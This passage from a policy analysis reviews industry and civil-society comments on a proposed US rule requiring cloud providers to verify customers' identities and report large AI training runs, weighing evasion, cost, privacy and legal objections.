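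Most of these measures check what customers do rather than who they are. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition gave a very different account of identity checks, writing that signup systems collect at most what a provider needs for payments and invoices and were not designed to validate identity documents. It added that providers "rarely, if ever" ask about beneficial owners. AWS's published signup process fits this description. The filings therefore support the claim that large providers look for abuse, but not that they know who their customers are.

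The claim that providers already make the checks in the proposed rule conflicts with the claim that those checks would cost millions. If providers already made them, a legal duty would add little beyond paperwork. The more careful filings avoid this contradiction by arguing that monitoring works better than identity checks and makes them unnecessary, but they offer very little evidence that the monitoring works.

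Small providers are a particular weakness, since an attacker can choose whichever provider has the weakest checks. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, said that they often can't afford tools to analyze logs or to prevent fraud and account takeovers, and that legal and reputational worries may discourage them from looking for abuse at all. He was arguing that they should be spared new costs, but his account also gives reason to doubt that their present checks are adequate.

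Most opponents wanted the department to build on its proposed exemption for companies with a program to deter abuse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024) describes work with the Cyber Threat Alliance on a version that a consortium of providers could run. The institute asked for time to set up such programs, a list of their minimum elements, and a fair process before the department revoked an exemption.

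The Internet Infrastructure Coalition noticed a flaw in the exemption. One of the warning signs a program had to consider was suspicious identity evidence, which a provider would see only if it collected identity evidence. BSA suggested automatic exemptions for companies that met recognized standards, such as international cybersecurity certifications. That would be simple to administer, but such a certificate mostly shows that a company protects its own systems, and is much weaker evidence that the company would notice a customer attacking someone else.

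Even an excellent abuse program wouldn't identify a customer's parent company or detect a large training run.

### Do identity checks stop attackers?

*Cloud Service Providers Argue for ‘Risk-Based Approach’ To Prevent Abuse* (Friedman, 2021) quotes BSA's doubts about the 2021 order. BSA wrote that many of the attackers in question were backed by foreign governments, and that anyone able to launch such attacks was skilled enough to get past the checks. In 2024, CCIA listed the obvious ways to do so: a false internet address, stolen login details or a stolen identity.

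This is probably the opponents' best argument against the rule as the department wrote it, but their filings offer less evidence for it than their confidence suggests. Voci cited a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that intruders in 2023 took an average of 62 minutes to spread beyond the first computer they broke into, and that the fastest took 2 minutes. These figures measure how quickly attackers move inside a victim's network, so they don't show how long attackers need to rent a server or whether an identity check would delay them.

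CCIA gave the example of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials have linked to China. The group hid its attacks behind hijacked routers and security cameras, which shows that skilled attackers can operate without renting servers. A know-your-customer rule could still be useful if it hindered less capable groups.

NSTAC's conclusion isn't based on measurements either. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition quotes the committee's admission that it "was not briefed on any rigorous studies" of the tradeoffs in trying to distinguish foreign abusers from domestic ones. The coalition treats this lack of evidence as a reason to reject the rule. That is reasonable, since the government should justify a new burden, but it also means nobody has shown that the checks would fail.

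NSTAC also warned that identity checks would enlarge the market for stolen identities, because attackers would need more of them. If so, the checks would raise attackers' costs but also harm the people whose identities were stolen. Neither side estimated whether the benefit would outweigh that harm.

The argument is much less persuasive for large AI customers. A company that rents 10,000 GPUs for 90 days has to pay about $65 million, negotiate a contract and have its engineers log in for months. A stolen card and a false US address would be of little use to it. The US-China Business Council (USCBC) argued that sophisticated actors could also evade checks on beneficial owners, and a company determined to deceive its provider might do so by having someone else hold its shares. But before November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent advanced chips abroad, so many had no reason to hide,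 and ordinary questions about ownership would have identified them.

### What would the checks cost?

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition reported one member's estimate that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up an identification program. The company would have to hire a vendor to verify identities, rebuild its signup process around the vendor's checks, and store the records securely. The member is unnamed and has an interest in a high figure, but its estimate covers setup costs that the department largely ignored.

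A fixed cost like this would hurt small companies most. Spread over the accounts opened in the first year, $1 million comes to $1 per account for a provider that opens a million and $100 for one that opens 10,000. A small company might reduce the cost by buying more of the process ready-made. E2E Networks, a smaller provider, does this through Stripe, but it doesn't publish the cost, so its example doesn't show whether this saves money.

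The coalition also compared cloud providers with banks. In a 2022 survey by Fenergo, which sells software for customer checks, banks reported that a single KYC review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. The Commerce Department had assumed $39 and 20 minutes. Many banks open personal accounts within a day, so the survey's figures must mostly describe reviews of business customers. They're a reasonable guide to the cost of tracing the owners of a company that wants thousands of GPUs, but not to the cost of checking a hobbyist's passport.

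The table compares these costs with what the three customers would pay for their machines, again assuming $3 per GPU-hour.

| Customer | Rental bill | $39 check | $500 review | $4,500 review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist, one GPU for 48 hours | $144 | 27% of the bill | 3.5 times the bill | 31 times the bill |
| Start-up, 64 GPUs for 30 days | $138,000 | 0.03% | 0.4% | 3.3% |
| Company, 10,000 GPUs for 90 days | $65 million | Under 0.0001% | 0.0008% | 0.007% |

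The cost argument is therefore strong against a rule without a computing threshold and very weak against one that covers only large customers. For the start-up, the argument's strength depends on how thorough the check is.

Opponents also feared that the rule would reach far beyond companies that rent out machines. According to the coalition, the industry category that best fits the department's definition had over 17,000 members in 2021, more than nine times the department's highest estimate. If the definition included web hosting, providers would have to check the customer behind every new website, and nearly 200 million sites were live at the time. BSA asked the department to state explicitly that the rule excluded services in which the provider supplies the software. Narrowing the definition this way would solve much of the problem without weakening the checks on machine rental.

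The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked for much more relief. If the department insisted on a rule, the coalition wanted no identity checks for mass-market services. For other services, it proposed that a provider could treat a customer as American if the customer signed up from an American internet address, gave an American billing address, or declared that they were American. For a foreign company, the provider would meet its duty to find the owners by asking at least twice around signup and once a year after that, even if it got no answer, so a company in Singapore could hide a parent company in Shenzhen by not replying.

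Voci proposed different requirements depending on a provider's size, complexity, products and risk. Size alone would be a bad basis for AI requirements, because a neocloud with a few dozen employees may rent out thousands of GPUs. Basing the requirements on how much computing the customer wants would make more sense.

### Would customers leave?

AWS told the department that the rule would be ineffective and might drive customers to foreign cloud providers or to less secure machines of their own, according to *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal* (Friedman, 2024). NetChoice (2024), a trade association for internet companies, also thought the checks could give foreign competitors an advantage. USCBC said Huawei and Alibaba, which it described as the largest providers after the American ones, would likely benefit, and it expected them to gain the most in emerging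 markets.

Neither USCBC nor the Chamber estimated how many customers would leave. Moving a large system to another cloud is expensive and slow, so an established customer probably wouldn't switch just to avoid showing a business registration. New customers would find it easier to go elsewhere, especially if an American provider took a week to approve an account and a foreign one took five minutes. BSA therefore wanted to let providers grant access while they verified a customer. That would keep signup quick, but an attacker might need only the few days before verification finished to do harm.

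The size of the disadvantage depends on what foreign competitors have to do. Voci wrote that foreign providers generally don't verify identities. But in India, AWS and its local competitors all have to validate customers' details. One exception doesn't disprove Voci's general claim, but it shows that checks needn't disadvantage American companies when the law applies equally to all providers. Feldgoise and Dohmen wanted allies to adopt matching rules for the same reason.

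The remote-access rule has since changed the comparison for advanced AI chips. If a Chinese company now leaves an American provider's data center in Virginia for one in Malaysia, it appears to move into the rule's reach. It could still turn to a provider in China, so USCBC's concern about Huawei and Alibaba remains. The rule doesn't restrict a Norwegian AI developer anywhere, so the developer would have a reason to rent from a non-American provider if only American providers had to report its training runs.

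Voci and the joint letter from CCIA and its co-signatories suggested limiting the reports on AI training to customers from countries of concern. Voci wanted the same limit on identity checks, or at least exemptions for customers from countries with close security or trade ties to the United States. This would reduce friction with allies, and the remote-access rule takes a similar approach. But a provider must know where customers come from before it can exempt them. Voci's list included countries that have free-trade agreements with the United States, such as Singapore, so the Shenzhen company's subsidiary there might have qualified for an exemption.

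### Can providers see what customers compute?

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wrote that providers can't monitor their customers' workloads, so they can't know when someone is training an AI model. The US-China Business Council said large customers want it that way because they store extremely sensitive data in the cloud and wouldn't do so if the provider could read it.

Voci was more specific, writing that a provider can normally see how much computing a customer uses, on what type of chip and over what period. This is a significant concession from the Chamber, whose members include global cloud companies, because these three facts are enough to identify most customers who could be training a very large model. The two filings may differ partly because the groups' members run different businesses. A small web host has less reason to measure FLOP than a company renting out GPU clusters.

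The stronger claim is also hard to reconcile with the industry's account of its own monitoring. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited automated systems that analyze metadata and compare an account's activity with its past behavior as evidence that providers already fight abuse. Such a system can show a provider that a customer has kept 10,000 GPUs busy for six weeks. The provider wouldn't know from this what data the customer was using, but it would know enough to ask questions.

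BSA wrote in 2024 that providers lacked the technical ability to tell what large computing jobs were for. The 2026 experiments on telling training from inference have further weakened that claim. It may still be true in a commercial data center with thousands of GPUs, but it's no longer safe to assume.

The objection to the rest of the reporting form holds up much better. The proposal would have required providers to report on a customer's training practices and cybersecurity, and the joint letter pointed out that providers don't readily have this information. Better sensors wouldn't show whether a customer had suffered a security breach in the past.

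Several filers proposed simpler triggers. Voci suggested requiring a report when a foreign customer used a set amount of computing, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, for training on export-controlled chips within a limited period, such as three months. Without a time limit, he argued, the duty would eventually apply to customers who had passed the threshold slowly while doing other things. But with a time limit, a customer could avoid the report by training more slowly. At 40 percent utilization, a customer would need about 32,500 H100s to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. With 30,000, the same run would take 98 days and would not trigger a report.

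The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted providers to be able to rely on a customer's own statement about whether its model was covered. BSA made a better proposal, under which foreign customers would report directly to the US government when they gained access to a very large amount of computing, and the provider would only check that they had done so. The government would then get its information from the customer, which knows the most about the model. Because the duty would depend on the amount of computing, the provider wouldn't have to decide whether the customer was training a model or running a chatbot. The customer might still lie about its plans, but it would have to lie to the government instead of leaving its provider to guess.

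### Privacy and conflicts with other laws

CCIA argued that the rule would lead companies to collect and keep personal information about every customer, because a provider can't be sure that a customer is American without checking. It feared that foreign governments would demand the records held by resellers in their countries, or copy the rule to identify journalists and dissidents. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition raised similar concerns about people under repressive governments who rely on virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's internet traffic. The Consumer Choice Center objected in *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) that the checks would threaten online speech.

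These are good reasons to keep VPNs and small accounts out of the rule. They are weak arguments against checks on large AI customers, because dissidents hiding from the police don't need computing on the scale of 10,000 GPUs. A company that uses that much computing also has less privacy to lose, although the provider would still hold personal details about its owners and managers.

BSA wanted providers to keep records for a maximum of 90 days instead of the proposed two years. A shorter period would reduce the danger of a leak, but it would also make investigations harder. If a victim discovered an attack five months after the attacker closed the account, the provider might already have deleted the name on the account.

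CCIA expected the rule to conflict with privacy laws in sixteen US states and with the GDPR, which requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need. The Department of Commerce had already answered similar concerns from the 2021 round, saying that it had tried to respect foreign law and that the data was either unprotected or within an exemption. That answer is too brief to be reassuring. The GDPR allows a company to process data to meet a legal obligation, but only one that comes from EU or member-state law. For an American requirement, a provider would need some other justification, such as a legitimate interest in preventing abuse. That might cover collecting a name and phone number, but keeping copies of every European customer's passport for two years would be harder to defend.

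European officials already worried about American access to their citizens' data, and Voci also feared that the rule would strengthen calls to exclude US cloud companies from parts of the European market. The rule never took effect, so his prediction remains untested.

The most serious legal objection concerned the reports on AI training. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids cloud providers to give the government a customer's records without a subpoena, court order or warrant. BSA found that the information in the proposed reports closely matched the information the act protects. Both include the customer's name, address, phone number and means of payment, and when and from where the customer connected. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) supported the goal of stopping foreign attackers but also objected to the reporting of subscriber information. CDT is a civil-liberties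 group that does not sell cloud services, so its objection is harder to dismiss as self-interest.

The act allows disclosure with the customer's consent, so a provider could ask for consent in its contracts. But a court might doubt that customers had agreed freely if they couldn't rent large amounts of computing without agreeing. Congress could remove that doubt by amending the act, so the objection applies to the department's rule but not necessarily to a reporting duty in a new law. The objection also doesn't apply to ordinary identity checks, because a provider could keep those records until investigators subpoenaed them.

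CCIA and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition also argued that the department was exceeding its powers under IEEPA, the emergency-powers law behind the rule. That law covers transactions with a foreign interest, while the checks would in practice reach Americans too. It also forbids regulating the flow of information across borders, even indirectly. That ban could be a real obstacle to covering proxy services and content delivery networks, which exist to move information, but it seems less of an obstacle to covering GPU rental.

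The coalition's complaint about the missing threshold is more convincing. The coalition expected the department to set the threshold without asking for comments, but the affected companies should have had a chance to comment.

### Microsoft's filing and its blueprint

Microsoft proposed customer checks in its 2023 blueprint, but it criticized the government's plans for them in comments both before and after. In 2021, it doubted that the government should rely on providers to verify national identity, given how sophisticated attackers are. In April 2024, it asked the department to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements", according to *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024). It wanted providers to be required to collect only the most useful data.

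Microsoft could consistently support identifying customers who rent supercomputers while opposing identity checks on every hobbyist. The blueprint's checks were part of a plan for highly capable models, licensed data centers and sensitive uses, while the 2024 rule would have applied to every foreign account. In 2021, Microsoft's skepticism about verifying national identity also concerned cyberattacks, against which the checks are least effective.

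Opposition to the 2024 rule's reporting requirements would be harder to reconcile with Microsoft's blueprint, which had suggested very similar reports a year earlier. BSA wanted foreign customers to report for themselves, but a trade association doesn't necessarily speak for each of its members. The objections Friedman describes are about data collection, so they don't show that Microsoft opposed the reporting requirements.

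Microsoft's support for customer checks depends heavily on the details. The blueprint didn't specify which documents a provider should examine, how long it should keep them or how many customers it should check. When the department proposed rules on these points, Microsoft wanted less data collection. Smith's call in December 2026 leaves the same details to Congress.
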